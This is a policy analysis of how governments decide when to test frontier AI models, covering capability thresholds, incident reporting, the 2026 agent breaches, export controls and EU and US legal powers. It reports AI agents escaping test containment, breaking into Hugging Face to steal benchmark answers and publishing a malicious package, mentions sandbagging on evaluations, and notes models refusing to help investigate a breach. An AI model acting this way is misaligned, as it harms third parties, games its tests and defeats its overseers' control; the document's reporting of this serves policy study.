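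Governments could reduce the work by screening models before testing them in full. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing a compute or capability screen that tells developers whether to expect a review, while keeping the detailed benchmarks classified. An automatically scored benchmark might take a day, and the models that did well on it would go on to specialists, who might need weeks. This seems the most practical way to avoid having to test every model fully just to decide which ones need a full test, provided that officials set the screening threshold low enough to catch models that score below their true ability by chance.

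Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models for testing as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives the most relevant score, since later training can add skills that an early version lacked, but it leaves the least time to fix any problems found. Because developers keep training models after release, De Mooy also wants officials to watch for significant later changes.

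### Measurement error near the line

Here is an invented example. A model becomes covered if it solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. The model's true success rate, meaning the share it would solve if the supply of similar tasks were endless, is 63%. It belongs above the line, but on any particular set of 100 tasks it may do better or worse than 63. The usual measure of that variation is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

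where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. The result is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. The model is only 3 points above the line, so an ordinary run of bad luck is enough to put it below. That happens about one time in four.

With 400 tasks and a line at 240, the standard error halves to 2.4 points, and the model falls short about one time in ten. Reducing that rate to one in a hundred would take roughly 1,400 tasks. That may be manageable for short puzzles, but not for realistic attacks that each need a purpose-built network.

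A model that belongs below the line can also reach it by chance. With a true rate of 57%, a model would score at least 60 out of 100 about three times in ten. Anyone who can choose among several results can exploit this variation. If a developer ran the 63% model on three fresh sets of 100 tasks and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below the line more than half the time.

The simplest remedy for a screening test is to lower the line. If 50 correct answers were enough to send a model on to the full test, the 63% model would miss the full test less than one time in 200. The lower line would also cause more unnecessary testing. A model with a true rate of 55%, which is below the real line, would go on to the full test about 87% of the time. That is reasonable if the only consequence is another test, but harder to justify if the score alone can delay a release.

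These calculations assume that the test measures the model's best performance, but it may not. Evaluators who write weak prompts or give the model poor tools will get a lower score than a determined attacker would. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Adding tasks does not correct this kind of error and can make the wrong result look more certain. If weak prompting lowers the example model's success rate from 63% to 55%, the model falls short of the line about 82% of the time with 100 tasks and about 97% of the time with 400, because the larger test measures the lowered rate more precisely.

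Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Another option is to require stricter protections unless the developer can rule out that a model has passed the threshold. Anthropic took this approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had passed its threshold for dangerous weapons knowledge, but it applied the stricter protections because it could no longer rule that out. Under such a rule, a model that scored 58 out of 100 would not be cleared, since its true rate would still be quite likely to exceed 60%.

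### Should the threshold be secret?

De Mooy notes that companies can arrange their training to stay under a known compute threshold. A developer could similarly evade a known capability threshold by training the model to do badly on the tested tasks, submitting a weaker version, or retesting until the model scored below the threshold. If the tasks became public, they could also end up in training data, and they might show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA considers feasible.

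Most of that protection, though, comes from hiding the tasks rather than the threshold. Students who know the pass mark is 60 still can't prepare answers to an exam they haven't seen.

Developers, however, cannot plan around a threshold they cannot see. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. Koopman complained partly that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label. Sharing the details privately would only partly solve this. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commentator who observed that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. The engineers who could change the model might therefore be unable to learn what was wrong with it.

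Secrecy also favours the companies that officials choose to brief. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the AI policy non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was signed by groups as politically far apart as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay confidential but wanted its standards and requirements published. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

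De Mooy uses export control as the model for a compromise. For decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds at which its rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is useful but inexact, because an engineer can choose the length of an encryption key and read it off the design, while a developer can't choose a model's hacking score that way. A score of "60 out of 100" also means little to a developer who has never seen the 100 tasks.

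A more helpful disclosure would describe the capability in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and include a public practice test of similar difficulty. Some developers would train for the practice test, but the NSA would still have its secret test. The case for disclosing at least this much is strong because the American system relies on developers to refer their own models. If they have no idea where the threshold is, careful developers will refer every model, while careless ones won't refer any.

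### The exclusion of open-weight models

Executive Order 14409 refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed. The framework introduced the exclusion for open models, and it also reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. Two models with identical hacking scores can therefore get different treatment because one developer plans to publish the weights.

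On the day officials told companies about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the government wanted to make US open-source AI the preferred choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The administration also argues that open models lower costs, support academic research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive information to an outside company. A 30-day review could burden a small open-weight developer more than it would burden Google. Nolan reports that some observers expect the exclusion to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

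There is a practical argument as well: officials don't need the developer's help to test an open model once it is out.

But by then everyone else can download the model too. If a later test goes badly, the developer of a closed model can add a filter, limit access or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model cannot recall the copies, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. If testing before release is worthwhile at all, it is most valuable for open models, so on security grounds it is backwards to exclude them rather than closed ones.

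Nolan adds that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But Chinese developers would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model under a voluntary American programme, so including open models would mainly have affected American developers such as Nvidia.

Some of those developers are unsure whether they want the exemption, because customers may come to see review as government approval and choose closed models that have it. A voluntary early test for open models that could not block their release would address that concern and give defenders some warning. But companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

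## Triggers based on events: incidents, warnings, new versions and foreign releases

An official evaluation can also begin in response to an event, such as when an AI agent breaks into a company, an expert panel issues a warning, a rival complains, or a Chinese laboratory releases a strong new model. This approach doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand how many FLOP or what hacking score is dangerous, but someone has to notice the event and tell the government, which then has to decide to test something.

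In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. These breaches are the best evidence so far of how event triggers work in practice.

### The agent breaches of 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. The attack took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

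On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, were being tested on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, with their refusals of hacking requests reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a server from which the models could install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke in to get them. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

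OpenAI had missed earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, and the attack on Hugging Face started 12 days later.

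Anthropic found its own breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The evaluation company Irregular ran the test environment, which had internet access by mistake, while Anthropic's prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no access. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In another, Claude got into a company's database.

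Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It had reached only two of the three by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

It is less clear what either company told the government. A White House official told Reuters that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, knew about the OpenAI incident and was monitoring it, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Neither company's own account mentions a report to a government testing body.

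### What counts as a reportable incident

Incident reporting rules differ mainly in whether someone must be hurt before an incident has to be reported. The table compares California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, with the EU's Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025.

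| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only through its results, such as a cyberattack | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and no test was designed to provoke it | Not listed separately | Same as California |
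| Harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days depending on the incident; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
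| Who normally gets the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

In both American texts, a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The 2026 breaches caused no known injuries, so California's rule on loss of control would not apply to them. Axios reported that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The one possible exception is California's deception category, which does not require an injury. The state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European code fits better because it covers cyberattacks.

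The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered OpenAI's case, since three of its four categories require no harm. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the 27 June alert had met that standard, OpenAI's report would have been due on 30 June, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

It is very uncertain whether that condition would be met, because the bill does not define loss of control. The OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue evidently did not think they had lost control. Anthropic could argue even more strongly that it had not, since it considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The answer to a narrower question, such as whether a model entered a system that its developer had not authorised it to use, would be much harder to dispute.

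Under the bill, even a prompt report would not guarantee a test. The report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything later regulations add. The Under Secretary must review each report but has no duty to test the model afterwards. Neither California's law nor the European code automatically requires a test.

According to Axios, the Trump administration's framework for covered frontier models has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release. The framework could still include a confidential channel, since Axios' account concerns public reports. Officials did not let companies photograph the document at the August briefing, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so the companies had to rely on memory.

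### What governments did after the breaches

On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time.

In September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel reviewed the incident and wider research but did not test the models. It said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

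The EU went further in October, when the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, nearly three months after OpenAI's announcement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office did so after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the answers and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

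The AI Act's research exemptions may limit those investigations. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. One of these exemptions could plausibly cover OpenAI's prototype, but the case for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker because it is a commercial product. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

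No public account up to early December mentions an official evaluation prompted by the breaches. OpenAI's announcement cited a UK AISI evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same post first revealed OpenAI's role, so the evaluation was hardly a response to the news. OpenAI turned to two private research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for a review of the models' behaviour, and Anthropic was in talks with METR.

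An official evaluation could still have been useful. Testers could put the same models in a properly sealed environment and see whether they look for a way out again and hide the attempt. That would help show how much of the problem lay in the models and how much in the security around them. But OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted its prototype, so the testers would need the company to restore it.

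### Warnings from the EU's scientific panel

The EU also has a formal way for experts to warn regulators about a model. On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced a panel of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*.

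The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts from the panel. More than half of the panel's members must vote for an alert, which means at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers, which include evaluating the model, or to close the alert. The panel cannot require an evaluation. The two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information at any time.

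The panel had probably not issued an alert by late November 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November describes the panel's work on the breaches in some detail but does not mention an alert. The panel could have issued one without publishing it, because the regulation does not specifically list alerts among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish.

The panel had less need for an alert in this case because it held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert would be more useful for a danger that the office had missed or preferred not to pursue. But the experts would first have to find out about the danger, and they are not allowed to work for AI developers. A request for a developer's confidential documents needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI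 Office can refuse it.

### Tips from companies and insiders

In the best-known tip of 2026, Amazon raised concerns about safety issues at Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Bessent does not oversee AI testing. Axios connects the tip with the dispute in which the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, but does not say whether Amazon's concerns led to a test.

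Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but it also builds competing ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether it acted as a worried partner or as a rival. Its concerns may have been correct either way, and a test is a good way to check them. A company without Amazon's connections could not expect to reach a cabinet member.

The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could ignore the public's. The bill also lacks protection for whistleblowers, which California's law gives to some employees. That is a serious gap because a developer's staff are the most likely to know about an incident that it has not reported.

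### New versions of a model already tested

A test result describes one version of a model with particular tools and safeguards. Developers change all of these after release. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a new report, including its own risk assessments, when it deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The bill's examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a feature.

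The definition is partly circular because a change counts only if it is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It also covers changes in how a developer deploys a model, but another clause of the bill uses the same phrase for further training. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Until then, a developer that retrained a model to be much better at hacking could argue that it hadn't changed the deployment, though officials might answer that the result was a new model.

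The European Commission's guidelines treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the earlier example of a model trained with 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than it takes to remove the model's safeguards.

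The OpenAI breach shows how much a change of settings can affect a model's behavior. An evaluation of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have given little indication of what the model would do with its refusals reduced and its hacking filters off.

### Foreign releases

The release of a notable foreign model has more than once led the US government to evaluate it, even without an incident. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the testing centre to evaluate frontier models from China. The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September and assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026.

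Testers can download open-weight models, so this trigger does not depend on anyone's honesty. But because the trigger is a model's release, the evaluation comes late. The DeepSeek evaluation appeared about eight months after DeepSeek-R1. No published rule defines a notable release, so a model without an official evaluation may be harmless, or the centre may not have chosen to test it.

American testers have examined Chinese models that had not attacked anyone, but no official test is known to have followed the break-ins by American models. Lack of access does not fully explain this difference, because the centre already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

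### Fixed schedules

A fixed schedule removes the need for anyone to notice an event. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outside assessors of the largest developers would report at least every six months. The European code asks its signatories to update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The assessors work for the developer and mainly review its safety policies and practices, and the European updates come from the developers, so neither is a repeat test by a government.

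If a dangerous change is equally likely to happen at any time, a check every six months will find it three months late on average. Checking quarterly halves that delay but requires twice as many checks. Scheduled checks suit gradual changes better than accidents, which can be over before the next check. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted about four days.

### Late and incomplete reports

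Event triggers take effect after something has gone wrong, often long after. Anthropic's earliest incident went undiscovered for about three months. A 72-hour deadline would have made no difference during that time, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer knows what happened.

Reporting duties can also give developers a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 runs. A review of a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of those six. A less careful developer could have stopped after such a sample, found nothing and truthfully reported no incidents. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to search the records of all their high-risk tests, which software can help them do.

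Event triggers can catch models that other triggers miss. OpenAI never intended to release its prototype, so pre-deployment evaluations might never have covered it. The FRONTIER Act's public reports have the same limit. They are due only when a developer deploys a model, and the bill does not count lending a model to an outside evaluator as deployment.

The bill does cover internal use in other ways. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule. Outside assessors would also examine internal use at the very largest developers. Smaller frontier developers would have neither duty. If one trained a dangerous model purely for its own use, the bill would not require it to tell the government anything until there was an incident.

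## How a trigger leads to a test: voluntary access, pressure and legal compulsion

A trigger leads to a test only if the government can get access to the model. For a closed model, officials have to ask the developer for access, pressure it to agree or use a law to compel it.

The United States has no federal law requiring developers to hand over models for testing. It relies on agreements and on an executive order that offers a voluntary review. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department showed that it could use export controls to take a model off the market. The EU has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026.

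### Voluntary testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the American testing centre in August 2024. When the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan, according to Axios. A spokesperson described the older agreements as memoranda of understanding. Such a memorandum usually records what each side intends to do, and neither side can normally enforce it in court.

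Such an agreement still saves time, because the centre and the developer can settle in advance who talks to whom and how to protect the model, instead of starting negotiations a few weeks before a launch. But the developer chooses when to offer the model. An outside test would be most useful if the developer's own tests turned up something alarming just before a launch that investors were waiting for, but the developer would then also have the strongest reason to delay it. A centre that depends on goodwill could not penalise the developer for the delay.

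Companies can also stay out. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies in the May announcement, although the Center for American Progress lists both as developers of frontier models.

Voluntary testing depends a good deal on working relationships, and the American centre has had trouble keeping its directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

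UK AISI works in much the same way. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments could test their models before release, and in 2025 the British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither step legally required developers to hand over a model.

A test that a company agrees to could be better than one it resents, although a resented test is better than no test. A law can make a company give testers access, but it can't easily make the company's engineers explain how to get the best performance out of the model. Without that help, testers may score the model too low. A cooperative developer may also volunteer a version with its safeguards off.

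### The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 adds a timetable to this voluntary system. A developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Officials originally planned 90 days, and the shorter period reportedly made the order more acceptable to the industry.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves. News reports often described this, somewhat inaccurately, as a 30-day review before public release. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and lets a group of banks and power companies use it from 31 March, the public might get it in April, next year or never. The order also doesn't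 define a trusted partner, and only provides for the developer and the government to choose them together.

The purpose of this early access is mainly defensive. The Federal Register text directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

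The window of "up to 30 days" sets few requirements for testing, though. It could last only two days, and the order doesn't specify which tests officials should run in that time, what result would count as bad, or what should happen after a bad result.

According to press accounts, the framework that officials completed in August sets some handling rules, including secure storage for the models, logs of who has access to them, and a preference for near-final versions. Secure storage matters to developers because every copy of the weights outside the company is another that a spy could steal. Logs make it easier to find out who was responsible for a theft, though they can't prevent one. The order also requires nondisclosure terms and protection for intellectual property.

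If testers need three weeks of the 30 days to find a serious weakness in a near-final model, the developer has nine days left to fix it, and the testers have no time to check the fix unless the developer postpones the release.

The order also rules out licensing, with a clause providing that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration had little choice, because the order cites no statute that would support a mandatory system and the courts would quickly have blocked one.

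Just Security argues that the largest developers sign up because they gain from it. They help design the rules and choose who gets early access, while smaller rivals have to catch up from outside. That may be part of the reason. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, which is hard to explain if it saw testing only as a burden. But within two weeks of the order, companies also had a much simpler reason to cooperate.

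### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators described what happened next in a letter to the administration, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

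US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Two weeks of private negotiation over restoring access followed, and Fall, who was still the testing centre's director, took part. On 26 June, the department allowed a defined group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July. But the department stated that it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

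The government's stated reason was national security. According to the senators, the department did not disclose the specific concern at first, and it was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Testers routinely find jailbreaks in large models, so a narrow one seems a weak reason to shut down two products worldwide unless it unlocked something unusually dangerous. That is possible, since Mythos had been known for its hacking ability since April, but outsiders can't judge without knowing what the jailbreak did.

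The department may not have intended a worldwide shutdown either. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users, so Americans lost access to the models too. An official who knew how the service worked could have foreseen this, but it isn't clear whether anyone asked.

Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the action, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The center is suspicious mostly because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying in court to have the company designated a "supply chain risk". Even a sound security decision can look like revenge when the government has a quarrel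 with the company and keeps its evidence secret.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Anthropic got part of its access back. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and wrote, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

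The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. So does *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that usually favours technology companies over regulators. The argument is that officials now decide when a company may release a frontier model and who may use it first, and that the company knows what could happen if it refuses.

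The threat can work even when a developer thinks the government would probably do nothing. OpenAI waited 12 days for its go-ahead, while the controls on Anthropic lasted 18. Suppose that a developer loses twice as much from a day of shutdown as from a day of delay, because paying customers lose a service they already use. Complying then means a loss of 12 units, and refusing means a loss of 36 if it leads to a shutdown. A developer that puts the chance of a shutdown above one in three will comply.

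There are decent arguments against calling this licensing. A licensing law normally forbids an activity until an official permits it, and no such law exists for AI models. OpenAI could legally have refused. Anthropic's models were already on the market, so the export controls were closer to a product recall than to a refused licence. Both cases also happened before the voluntary framework existed, since the order had given officials until August to design it. They may have been improvisations that the framework was meant to replace.

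The Center for American Progress also sees a stark contradiction between the export controls and the clause ruling out licensing. Legally, though, the clause limits only what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models, and another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws.

The export controls therefore didn't break the order, though they made its promise worth much less to a developer.

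"Approval under pressure" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. Two cases in one month aren't enough evidence to call the arrangement a licensing system, because outsiders don't know whether later models also needed approval. The arrangement is worse than licensing in one respect. A licence applicant can normally find out what to prove, but according to the FAI post, nobody, including the government, knows what a developer must do to satisfy the government.

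In their letter, the senators asked whether a company would get the protections that usually come with a licence: notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It warns that without such limits, a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

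The senators also worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown, but share prices move for many reasons. They also noted that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused to help. That is a drawback of strict safeguards, but it would be a reason to criticise the government only if official pressure had made the safeguards stricter.

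Pressure can get officials access to a model, since a company that wants to make its product available again is unlikely to refuse a test. But pressure doesn't guarantee that anyone runs a test. OpenAI, for example, "previewed" its models' capabilities to the government, which could mean anything from a slide presentation to weeks of hands-on testing.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU AI Act gives the Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, and these powers build on each other. The AI Office carries out most of the work of using them.

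Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information, including the results of the developer's own safety tests. If this information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It first has to consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model) or other technical means, including source code.

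Article 93 then lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also restrict the model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can offer binding commitments instead.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

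This is much stronger than anything in the United States, because the developer knows the rules beforehand and can challenge a fine in court. But while the Commission can keep a model off the European market, it can't stop a developer from selling it elsewhere. API access may also be too little for a good test if the safeguards stay on, in which case the office would have to argue that it needs one of the "further" technical means that the Act allows.

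The agent breaches of 2026 may be the first serious test of these powers. The Commission is reportedly planning formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. These could lead to an evaluation under Article 92, but the Commission could also decide the cases on documents alone. A court might first have to decide whether the Act's research exemptions cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

### Bills for mandatory testing in the United States

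Several senators want to give the American government a similar power. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in the summer of 2026, would give the job to the NSA.

| | EU AI Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Secure A.I. Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Department of Energy | NSA |
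| What the developer provides | Access through an API or other means, including source code | On request: code, training data, weights and details of the training | Weights and runtime details, at least 21 days before release |
| What can follow a bad result | Required fixes, restriction or withdrawal | A report to the developer; no automatic ban | Guidance that the developer may choose to follow |
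| Penalty for refusing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | At least $1 million a day, and no release | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available |

Neither American bill sets a pass mark. Under the U.S. Senate text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer that took part in the programme and got a terrible result could still release the model. The bill is mostly meant to gather evidence. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing. The programme would also have to develop options for government control of superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

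The bill covers open-weight models, since it counts publishing one as deployment. This closes the gap that the administration's framework left open.

Warner's bill has a similar structure. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes it as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. A board based at NIST would develop the evaluations used to decide which models the law covers, and the NSA's director would share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions". The fines, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), look too small. A developer that ignored the law for a month would owe at least about $3 million, which could be less than it earns from a popular model in a day.

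A test is still worth having even if the government can't block the model's release. It would warn officials, and a developer that released a model after a bad report would find it hard to plead ignorance in court. But if the result is alarming enough, the government would again have to improvise with export controls.

On 24 September 2026, Warner tried again with a different bill, which he introduced with Senator Brian Schatz (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

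The failure is weak evidence of how many senators support the idea, because a single objection defeats a request of this kind and Warner had predicted that it probably wouldn't pass. Belmore says the bill would require AI companies to test new models before release, so the tests would not necessarily be official evaluations.

Cruz also chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which has had the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since September 2025. A year later, the bill's sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

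A separate group of senators was negotiating a broader law. They considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and allied advocacy groups objected to overriding state laws. They asked for mandatory independent audits and government standards, and wanted states to remain free to go further. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

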